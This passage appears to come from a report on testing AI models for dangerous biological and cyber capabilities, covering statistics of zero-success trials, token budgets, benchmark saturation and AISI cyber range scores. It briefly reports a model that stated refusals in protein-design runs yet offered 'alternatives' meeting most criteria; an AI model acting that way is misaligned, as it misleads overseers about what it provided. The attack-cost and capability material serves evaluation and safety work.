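The formulas assume independent runs, but runs can share a cause of failure. A misconfigured practice machine will make a thousand runs fail for the same reason, and the 3/n rule will then give a meaningless bound of 0.3%. A positive control guards against this too. Testers can also miscount trials. As Kaur points out, an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each responding to the last reply, has run only one trial.

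A tester who wants to generalise from the tasks in the set to similar ones learns less from ten runs at one task than from one run at each of ten tasks. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With ten runs per task and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the screen's 780 runs are equivalent to about 410 independent runs.

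The second assumption is that the attacker uses the same model, scaffold and budget as the tester. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that results under AISI's usual token limit and simple scaffold understate what models can do. An attacker may also spend less by stopping runs early, since successful runs of Irregular's network attack cost far less than failed ones. Assuming every success came before a run had cost $10, an attacker who stopped each unfinished run at $10 would pay about $240 per success instead of $965.

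A newer version of the same model can succeed at a task the earlier version failed. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in three of ten attempts. The first result may well have been right for the version tested. But if AISI made ten attempts, the result could not have ruled out a success rate below 26% even for that version.

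Third, the tasks must represent real targets. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier than a well-defended network in those respects. Yet failing on an easier range can leave relevant skills untested. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. Kaur points out that a test with no successes puts no limit on real-world harm without an assumption connecting the two.

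A lower limit on cost also holds only while prices stay the same, and prices are falling. Erol and colleagues found that between May 2024 and February 2025 the lowest cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a search that rules out costs below $3,300 today will rule out only costs below $330 to $670 a year from now. Irregular suggests rerunning tests regularly or publishing token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can apply current prices.

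### When a failed attempt ends the attack

Expected cost per success is a suitable measure when an attacker can keep trying. Irregular has in mind criminals with modest resources who attack many systems at once, don't need to breach any particular one, and face few consequences when an attempt fails. A failed cyberattack often leaves the target unchanged, so the attacker only has to pay for another run to try again.

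Irregular concedes that expected cost per success is misleading when a failed attempt would alert the defenders, close off the route or set off a political crisis, as might happen when a state attacks one sensitive system. For example, a model that solves a task in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run has a lower expected cost per success ($224) than a hypothetical model that solves it in 90% of runs at $500 per run ($556). But an attacker with only one chance is 53 times as likely to succeed with the second model.

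The measure also assumes that the attacker can recognise success. An intruder usually knows whether a break-in worked, but a novice with 60 different laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which one is right, and testing each could take weeks and use up scarce materials. In biology, running the model therefore accounts for only a small part of the time and money needed to try again.

Many attacks fall between unlimited retries and a single chance, because a failure wipes out some but not all of the attacker's progress. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how much this matters. They treat an attack as a chain of milestones, with the tester starting the AI model from a prepared position at each one. Their example is a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed ten runs at every one of four milestones. They ask how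 many attempts an attacker could make with the chance of completing the whole chain still no more than 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the record of forty failures covers 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the attacker keeps each milestone once reached, it covers only ten. An attacker who must start over needs to pass all four milestones in an unbroken run, so when success is rare, the chance of completing the chain in B attempts is roughly B × p⁴, where p is the chance of passing a milestone on one attempt. If the attacker keeps milestones, the chance is roughly (B × p)⁴/24, which grows much faster with the number of attempts. An intruder who keeps a foothold after a failed step is closer to this second case, so a test report that gives only the forty failures omits essential information about whether the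 attacker keeps progress after a failure.

Both figures assume that a model's chance of passing each milestone never exceeds the rate in the test, whatever happened at earlier milestones. This assumption can fail when success at several milestones has the same cause. Suppose one target in ten is so badly configured that every step works, and no step works on the others. Each step then has a 10% success rate, but a two-step attack also succeeds against 10% of targets, while multiplying the two rates would give 1%.

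### Safety margins

Because a test can understate a model's ability, a developer needs to act before the measured result reaches the level it considers dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the upper end of the confidence interval with the danger threshold and testing more if the interval overlaps it. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate on a critical task. If the model fails all ten attempts, the upper bound is still 26%, so more testing is needed. If it also fails the next four, the bound falls to 19%, which is below the threshold.

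The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the runs. Better scaffolds, falling prices or later training could still improve the results, so the threshold also needs a margin. For open-weight models, Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert, because users can remove safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw the model.

Suppose a developer wants to be confident that an attack will still cost more than $1,000 per success in a year. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold by then, and assuming attackers' scaffolds are twice as efficient as the developer's, the developer must rule out costs below $10,000 to $20,000 per success now. By the S/3 formula, that takes $30,000 to $60,000 of failed runs on each task. Testing all 78 tasks in the example would cost $2.3 million to $4.7 million, or 5% to 9% of the cost of a $50 million training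 run. A developer would sensibly reserve such a search for the few tasks closest to real harm.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reverses the burden of proof. It counts a model as over the threshold only if its uplift is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Small human trials often miss real effects, so a developer who relied on this rule alone could pass more easily by testing less. Under the rule from Raman and colleagues, testing less widens the interval and makes passing harder.

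The significance rule makes more sense for confirming a danger, and Gupta and colleagues distinguish preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings. The upper bound is the better guide for deciding whether a model can skip an in-depth assessment. Raman and colleagues add that a small but detectable increase in ability should prompt more testing but not automatically count as intolerable, since otherwise developers would have a reason to avoid sensitive tests.

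## Question sets and sequence benchmarks in biology

Testers can let a model attack a practice network, but they cannot safely let it help grow a dangerous virus, so first-pass tests in biology rely heavily on written questions. They use the score as a proxy for the help a model might give someone in a laboratory. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight developers had published and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

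### Writing and scoring the questions

In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, describes how it made the VCT. Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own experiments. Each question presents a laboratory problem, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web access and discarded any they could answer. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. The test excludes general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

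To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in their stated specialities. The virologists averaged 22.1%. This score is low for experts partly because the recommended format is strict, requiring a correct answer to pick out every true option in a list. Each answer key also reflects the consensus of several virologists, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse at finding that consensus than it had expected.

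The question format can affect whether a benchmark shows progress between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give the example of OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor, o1. Both scored 59%, suggesting no progress, when OpenAI used an early version of the VCT with one correct option per question. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

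LAB-Bench covers ordinary biology research, including reading figures, searching databases, handling DNA sequences and troubleshooting protocols, which are written instructions for experiments. Its questions are multiple-choice. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LABBench2* that this format made grading easier but the test somewhat less realistic. In the troubleshooting part, the question writers put an error into a published protocol and the model has to find the fix. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

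WMDP was the only one of the three built around weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Specialists worked out how a model might contribute to an attack, then wrote questions about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material so it could publish the rest.

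On four-choice questions, a model that guesses at random should score about 25%. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 70% would then correspond to answering 60% of the questions without guessing. Real models can often eliminate one or two options, so this estimate probably still overstates the share they can answer without guessing.

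### Where models stand

In 2025, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered, and later models have outscored all of them.

| Tested | Model | VCT score | Virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% | 100% |
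| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's question sets. The model scored 68% on one of them, World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

Small differences between these scores don't mean much. SecureBio gives the GPT-5.5 result as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3, a margin that seems to cover only the variation between repeated runs. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the problems a virologist might meet, the choice of questions adds a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Human baselines can be even less reliable. One expert in the World-Class Bio comparison had answered only two questions in their own field.

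The older sets leave little room to measure further progress. Laurent and colleagues report that models score near the maximum or above human level on several parts of LAB-Bench, and Ho and Berg already considered both LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated in June 2025.

### Ruling out, and how saturation ended it

When Li and colleagues published the WMDP test, they wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They also explained that a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the series of steps needed to make a weapon. Ho and Berg interpret biology benchmarks in general the same way.

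Scoring below experts on a question set is stronger evidence that a model is harmless than scoring above them is that it is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of models that could substantially help a novice would beat the experts, and so would 20% of harmless models. A harmless model would then be 80 times as likely as a dangerous one to score below the experts (80% against 1%), but a dangerous model would be only about five times as likely as a harmless one to score above them (99% against 20%).

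Suppose models get better at biology until 95% of the harmless ones also beat the experts. A high score is then almost as likely from a harmless model (95%) as from a dangerous one (99%), so the developer learns very little from it. A low score would still be somewhat reassuring, but hardly any new model would get one.

According to SecureBio, Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The top score is about 54%, so the test can still distinguish between models. But Reed and colleagues note that expert performance is a natural threshold for ruling out risk, and every leading model is now likely to exceed it. A developer could set a higher threshold, but nobody has established at which VCT score, if any, a model becomes dangerous.

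Harder tests only partly solve the problem. Laurent and colleagues wrote more than 1,900 new tasks for LABBench2, most of which require the model to write an answer instead of choosing one. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model. Some of the largest drops came when models had to find the right paper and then locate a figure or table in it. Database searches also remained difficult. One model scored lower because its interface didn't accept the necessary file types. Failures like these are weak evidence that a model is safe to release, because a user could find the document and paste it in.

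Question sets are still a cheap way to identify weak models. A small model that scores close to chance on WMDP probably can't offer a novice much, unless its developer has trained it to do badly. Li and colleagues also designed WMDP as a target for "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, caution that a lower score after unlearning doesn't prove the knowledge has gone. Researchers have found hazardous information inside models whose answers suggested that unlearning had worked.

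### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. It intended this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons such as pandemic pathogens, and use them. Anthropic didn't claim that Opus 4 could do this. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and wrote, as Ho and Berg quote it, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had stayed below even Anthropic's most cautious biological thresholds.

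Ho and Berg thought the published tests were poor evidence that amateurs could make biological weapons with a model's help. They still judged Anthropic's decision largely justified. The tests covered a decent part of the path to a weapon, and models did well on them. Sceptics wanted evidence from physical experiments, which was expensive and hard to collect for every release. A developer that waited for it would meanwhile be releasing models without knowing whether they were dangerous.

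This reasoning depends on how much the precautions harm legitimate users. If they mostly affect a narrow band of virology questions, applying them to a harmless model is a modest mistake. Permanently withholding a model's weights on the same evidence would be harder to defend, because legitimate users would lose much more.

Question sets also matter less to the decision about safeguards when developers act on uncertainty. If a developer adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger, and no capable model can pass the test for ruling it out, every capable model gets them. In its August 2026 update, OpenAI treated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and gave them the same safeguards as the original GPT-5.6 release. By then, question sets were more useful for tracking how fast models were improving than for deciding which ones needed safeguards.

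### Doubts about the threat models

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) question the assumptions behind such tests. They argue that showing a model increases biological risk requires a sound threat model, meaning an account of how its help would lead to an attack, and a reliable way to test that account, and they found neither. The usual threat model for language models assumes that easier access to information makes an attack more likely, but information is needed mainly at an early stage. An attacker must still obtain materials, gain practical skills, produce the agent and release it. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that measured how better information affected those later stages.

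The review also covered four studies of people planning attacks with a model's help. Three compared the model with internet access alone, and each either found no significant benefit or reported a small one without saying whether it was significant. The review concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and recommended studying the whole chain of steps and paying more attention to models built for biology.

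That conclusion about current models is now two years old and predates the scores in the table. The criticism of the threat models is less dated, and it applies to reassuring results as well as alarming ones, since testers may have misjudged what limits attackers. The argument therefore supports finding out which steps actually stop people, but not releasing a model without precautions.

Ho and Berg consider two of the main obstacles that sceptics say tests miss. The first is hands-on skill that people learn only by doing. Ho and Berg accept that written tests miss it, but note that expert virologists don't seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles. The second is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which existing tests barely cover. Ho and Berg reply that quite a few people already have such access. Neither reply is conclusive, and they say they are unsure how strong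 the objections are.

### Hands-on knowledge and leaked questions

The VCT comes closer to practical work than most question sets because its questions are based on problems their writers had met at the bench. Knowledge of this kind often passes between colleagues and never reaches a textbook. SecureBio thinks models have pieced much of it together from papers, online forums and patents. But a model's ability to explain why a culture failed doesn't show that a novice could follow its advice, which has to be tested in trials with novices.

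The questions also make the task easier for the model, because an expert has already chosen the relevant details, taken a usable picture and noticed that something is wrong. Cai (2025) notes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the VCT is also limited to single exchanges. A real user could ask follow-up questions, but could also go further wrong with each one. SecureBio concedes that asking a good troubleshooting question takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can teach a beginner enough to ask one.

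Leaked questions also distort scores. If the training data included the questions or close copies, a model can recall answers without understanding the problems. The risk is greatest for public sets such as WMDP. Leaks cause false alarms and make tests saturate sooner. Well before models have the ability a test was meant to measure, their scores may be too high for the test to rule it out.

Refusals lower scores, and correcting for them is hard. On SecureBio's test about especially worrying human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Leaving out refused questions is better than counting them as wrong, but the few that remain may be unusually easy. Testing a version of the model without refusal training, as the imaginary company in the first section did, is more reliable.

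When models score near the top of a benchmark, errors in its answer key become a problem. SecureBio saw a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and some of the remaining "errors" on the VCT may be mistakes in the key. SecureBio began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

### Thin reporting

Outsiders can weigh these problems only if developers explain how they tested. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological question sets. It covers details such as the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the human baseline. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a report on a bad test can still meet the standard. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer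 can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write the standard, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report.

Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and the accounts of individual tests scored lower. OpenAI's account of its protocol-troubleshooting test at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, and its account of a set of long-form questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

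None of the reports included a sample question or a full description of the elicitation. They also didn't state which results would have changed the company's conclusion, so a reader can't tell whether the test could have affected the release. Google DeepMind also left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The VCT comparison favors the model, though, because the experts had taken the harder format.

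These counts involve judgement, and reporting may have improved since. In 2026, SecureBio launched a public dashboard of scores for models from nine companies, all tested with the same settings. The dashboard makes models easier to compare, but it can't show what a developer did in its own tests or how it used the results. Several companies had published even less than the three that Reed and colleagues studied. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had released any information about biological testing.

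### Models that write DNA and protein

A model trained only on DNA or protein can't take any of these tests because it can't interpret questions in English. It reads a string of letters that stand for the building blocks of a molecule, and it usually outputs more letters or a number, such as the estimated effect of a mutation. Chan and colleagues point out that such a model also has no representation of its user's intent, so developers can't train it to refuse harmful requests as they do with a chatbot.

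In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues found that the few published biosecurity studies had mainly assessed language models. They knew of no published outside assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. They recommend testing what a model lets users do instead of checking it against a list of known pathogens, because new risks may not be on the list. They would start with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic.

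There are many models to test. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey's researchers examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

Testers can measure how well a biological sequence model predicts the effects of mutations or writes sequences that would work. Chan and colleagues warn that simple statistics, such as a sequence's length and the proportions of its letters, are enough to solve some sequence benchmarks. For example, if a test requires a model to separate two groups of viruses, and one group's DNA happens to contain more of the letters A and T, a program that only counted letters could score well without using any information about what the viruses do.

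*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) contains a clear example of this. A DNA model called HyenaDNA scored several versions of a short stretch of DNA that helps control a gene, and its scores depended on the share of A and T letters and hardly at all on the order of the letters. The standard version, which is 89% A or T, scored 0.63, and random letters with the same share scored 0.62. A version made entirely of A and T scored 0.67, and one with only 56% scored 0.54.

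The obvious safeguard is to include scrambled sequences with the same mix of letters and check that the model scores lower on them. If it doesn't, the test isn't measuring the ability in question, so a high score is no reason for alarm and a low score isn't very reassuring.

Language models can write protein sequences, which ordinary safety tests assess poorly because their graders are designed to read text. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 language models with 631 requests to design toxin-like proteins. Software checked whether the model had complied, whether the sequence resembled a plausible natural protein, and whether a classifier predicted it to be toxic. The risk score is the share of all requests that led to a sequence passing every check. When language models graded the same output, the best one caught only 17.5% of the sequences the software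 had flagged.

The models' risk scores ranged from zero to 50.7% and had almost no correlation with their refusal rates (−0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1). The ten models that refused nothing had risk scores from zero to 24.4%, partly because some of them couldn't write a plausible protein.

Refusal rate and risk score were almost uncorrelated across all 32 models, but among the 27 that refused no more than 90% of requests, models that refused more tended to have higher risk scores. Quan and colleagues attribute this to ability, because the models that refused some requests were also better at writing proteins. The other five models all scored 1.1% or less, since a refused request can't produce a flagged sequence.

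Refusals can hide differences in capability between models. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of requests and scored 24.1%, while DeepSeek-V3 refused none and scored 24.4%, so their total scores make them look equally risky. On the requests each model accepted, GPT-5.2 scored about 42% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 24%. If the refused requests were similar to the others, a version of GPT-5.2 that didn't refuse would have scored much higher than DeepSeek-V3.

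Even the line between refusing and complying can be unclear. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 on a protein-design workflow, the model stated a refusal in every run of the planning task but often went on to offer an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A program that searched only for refusal statements would have counted all of these runs as refusals.

Refusal rates also mix caution about a dangerous target with caution about a type of task. According to the subtitle of *RefusalBench* (2026), refusal rate "misranks" leading models. The benchmark separates the two kinds of caution with 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set involve the same protein-design task and differ only in the official risk classification of the target. If a model refuses all three, this shows that it avoids the task, but not that it can recognise the dangerous target.

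Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their risk score is only a computational proxy. No laboratory made or tested the proteins. The toxicity classifier looks only at the proportions of amino acids in a sequence, so it could be open to the same kind of shortcut that affected the DNA model. For a typical model with a risk score of at least 1%, the classifier flagged about 95% of the sequences, so most of the differences between models came from the plausibility check. The benchmark is also about toxins, which can't spread from person to person, while Pannu and colleagues propose giving priority to tests for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic.

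## Agent tests of cyber ability

Cyber tests can come much closer to real misuse than biology question sets, because the model attacks a practice system. The tester still has to decide how many tokens to allow, since a model may fail a task on one budget and solve it reliably on a larger one.

### Flags and ranges

In a capture-the-flag task, the model starts at a command line and must exploit a security flaw in the target to find a hidden string, called the flag. A program scores the run 1 if the model submits the correct string and 0 if it doesn't. Each task tests only one or two skills, such as attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code.

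AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of the institute's tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security training, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI measured Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on expert tasks at 73%.

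A score of 0 or 1 is easy to produce and hard to dispute, but a model that was one command away from the flag gets the same 0 as a model that never got started. A cyber range gives partial credit. Its builders connect several machines, leave weaknesses that form a chain, and count how many steps the model completes. A range also tests whether a model can keep a long operation going, for example by using what it learned on one machine to enter the next.

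In the tests described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI told models whether they had finished a task but gave no hints about partial progress. A model could therefore try an answer, learn that it was wrong and carry on. This is reasonably realistic, because an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

### Budgets of 50 million tokens

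Until late 2025, testers had little reason to pay for long runs. Models lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget usually didn't help. To check whether this was still true, AISI and Irregular each ran models from before November 2025 and models from that month on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model can fit 50 million tokens in its context window, so AISI added a tool that condenses the earlier record and lets the model continue.

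Success rates kept rising as token budgets grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the model would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens and 41% with 200 million.

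The tester could instead spend the same 50 million tokens on 25 short runs of 2 million each. If every task had a 5% success rate and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success per task would be 72%, far better than with one long run. But a 5% average can also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, and then repeating short runs adds nothing. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget between several attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment. Cyber tasks are of this kind, although the study didn't make this comparison on them.

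AISI says that it couldn't separate the effects of the scaffold and the model, and that it made too few runs to measure success rates precisely. The effect of a larger budget varies by subject. When McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual maximum budget on a hard software-repair benchmark, scores rose by only 0.3 points, and on a set of medical questions every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

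On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The paper's standard for "still improving" is low, though. A model's success rate had to be rising by only one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. With five runs on each task, two late successes out of 355 runs would be enough. The result shows that the models hadn't reached their limit at 50 million tokens, but not that a larger budget would raise their success rates by much.

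### Why a cap hides the longest tasks first

In a later study, AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 78 cyber tasks and compared the tokens it used with the time a skilled person would need. It did the same with 211 software tasks from METR. In both sets, the tokens needed (T) rose with human time (h) as a power law:

T = a × hᵇ

Here a is the number of tokens needed for a task that takes a person one hour, and AISI estimated the exponent b at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At those values, a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

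This rise is slower than in AISI's rounded figures, which are millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's. With an exponent of 1, a 40-hour task needs 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. The billion-token runs in the cost section are therefore a high estimate.

Suppose b is 1 and every hour of human work takes 1.5 million tokens. The second figure matches "The Last Ones", a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model in AISI's study completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

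| Time for a skilled person | Tokens needed | Possible with 2.5 million? | Possible with 10 million? | Possible with 50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.4 million | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 hour | 1.5 million | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 hours | 6 million | no | yes | yes |
| 12 hours | 18 million | no | no | yes |
| 20 hours | 30 million | no | no | yes |
| 40 hours | 60 million | no | no | no |

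A limit of 2.5 million tokens gives a model enough for a full attempt at only the two shortest tasks. Even if it could do every task with more tokens, its results would look like those of a model that can do only the easy ones. More runs wouldn't help, because every run on the longer tasks would stop too soon. The 3/n rule would then give a low upper bound on the success rate at 2.5 million tokens, but no bound on what an attacker could achieve with more.

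Individual tasks vary widely around the trend. AISI had only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. How long a task takes a person is a useful guide to the token budget a model needs, but some long tasks take few tokens.

AISI summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased AISI's estimate for the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, and its estimate for one recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

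These increases are six- or sevenfold, although the token budget grew 20-fold. Under the power law, 20 times the tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long. The models therefore failed some long tasks because they lacked the ability to do them, and not just because they ran out of tokens.

The 14-hour figure is also less reliable than it looks. The longest task in AISI's set in May 2026 was 12 hours long, so the estimate probably extends past anything the models attempted. People had timed themselves on just over a third of the tasks, and experts guessed the times for the rest. AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million limit, the newest models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The low limit keeps the test from saturating, but it also makes a low score poor evidence that a model is safe.

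A low token limit can also make progress look slower than it is. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If time horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit, as AISI estimated in February, they would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one.

### Finding a sensible budget

Budgets can also be too large. A run stuck on an approach that won't work will continue until something stops it. To find a reasonable limit, AISI suggests calculating the expected cost per success at several budgets and looking for the budget where it is lowest. This requires only one set of long runs, because the records show which runs had succeeded by any earlier point.

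All figures in this example are assumed. A tester runs a model 100 times on one hard task at $1 per million tokens. One run succeeds after 2 million tokens, nine after 8 million, 20 after 15 million and five after 40 million. The other 65 never succeed.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 1 | $250 | $250 |
| 10 million tokens | 10 | $974 | $97 |
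| 20 million tokens | 30 | $1,774 | $59 |
| 50 million tokens | 35 | $3,824 | $109 |

At the lowest limit, the tester pays for 99 runs that are cut off before they can finish. The cost per success falls until the limit reaches 20 million tokens. Above that, it rises, because only five more runs succeed while the 65 that never succeed each use another 30 million tokens. AISI's and Irregular's own curves for difficult tasks also fell and then rose.

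A sensible attacker would stop runs at about 20 million tokens, so $59 is the best estimate of what the attack costs. A tester who used only the 50-million figure would overestimate that cost by almost a factor of two. But the cheapest budget isn't always large enough to test whether a model can do a task. If the tester combines many tasks into one curve, the easier ones produce most of the successes and largely determine which budget is cheapest, while the hardest task may need a much larger budget before the model first succeeds.

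A screen therefore also needs to track reach, which McFadyen and colleagues define as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five runs. AISI is trying to work out "minimum informative budgets" by finding the budget at which reach stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues require two successes to exclude lucky ones, but in a misuse screen a single success also deserves a closer look, because an attacker who can retry needs only one.

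Budgets from different testers can be hard to compare because testers may count tokens differently. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, limited each capture-the-flag run to 1 million "weighted tokens" in its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). That number is a fiftieth of AISI's limit, but the weighted total includes all output, 23% of new input and only 2% of total input. The 50-million-token run in the cost section, which was mostly cached text, would count as about 1.8 million weighted tokens. For runs like that, CAISI's limit is equivalent to roughly 27 million ordinary tokens.

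### Scores on "The Last Ones"

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the model begins with access to the network. The scores AISI has published since early 2026 show how quickly a fixed test can stop being able to rule out danger.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
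|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | not published | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | not published | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 million | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |

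The scores at 10 million tokens come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. Their best run reached step 22. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview reached step 22 on average and completed every step in three of its ten runs.

The step count can overstate progress, because the later steps take longer. A human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole range, by the paper's estimate, but only about 6 for the first 22 steps. A run that completed those 22 steps, 69% of the total, had therefore done only 43% of the work. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.

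Averages also mix complete attacks with runs that got stuck. If three of Mythos Preview's runs completed all 32 steps and the average was 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. For Kimi K3, the nine unsuccessful runs averaged about 15, close to the Opus 4.6 average.

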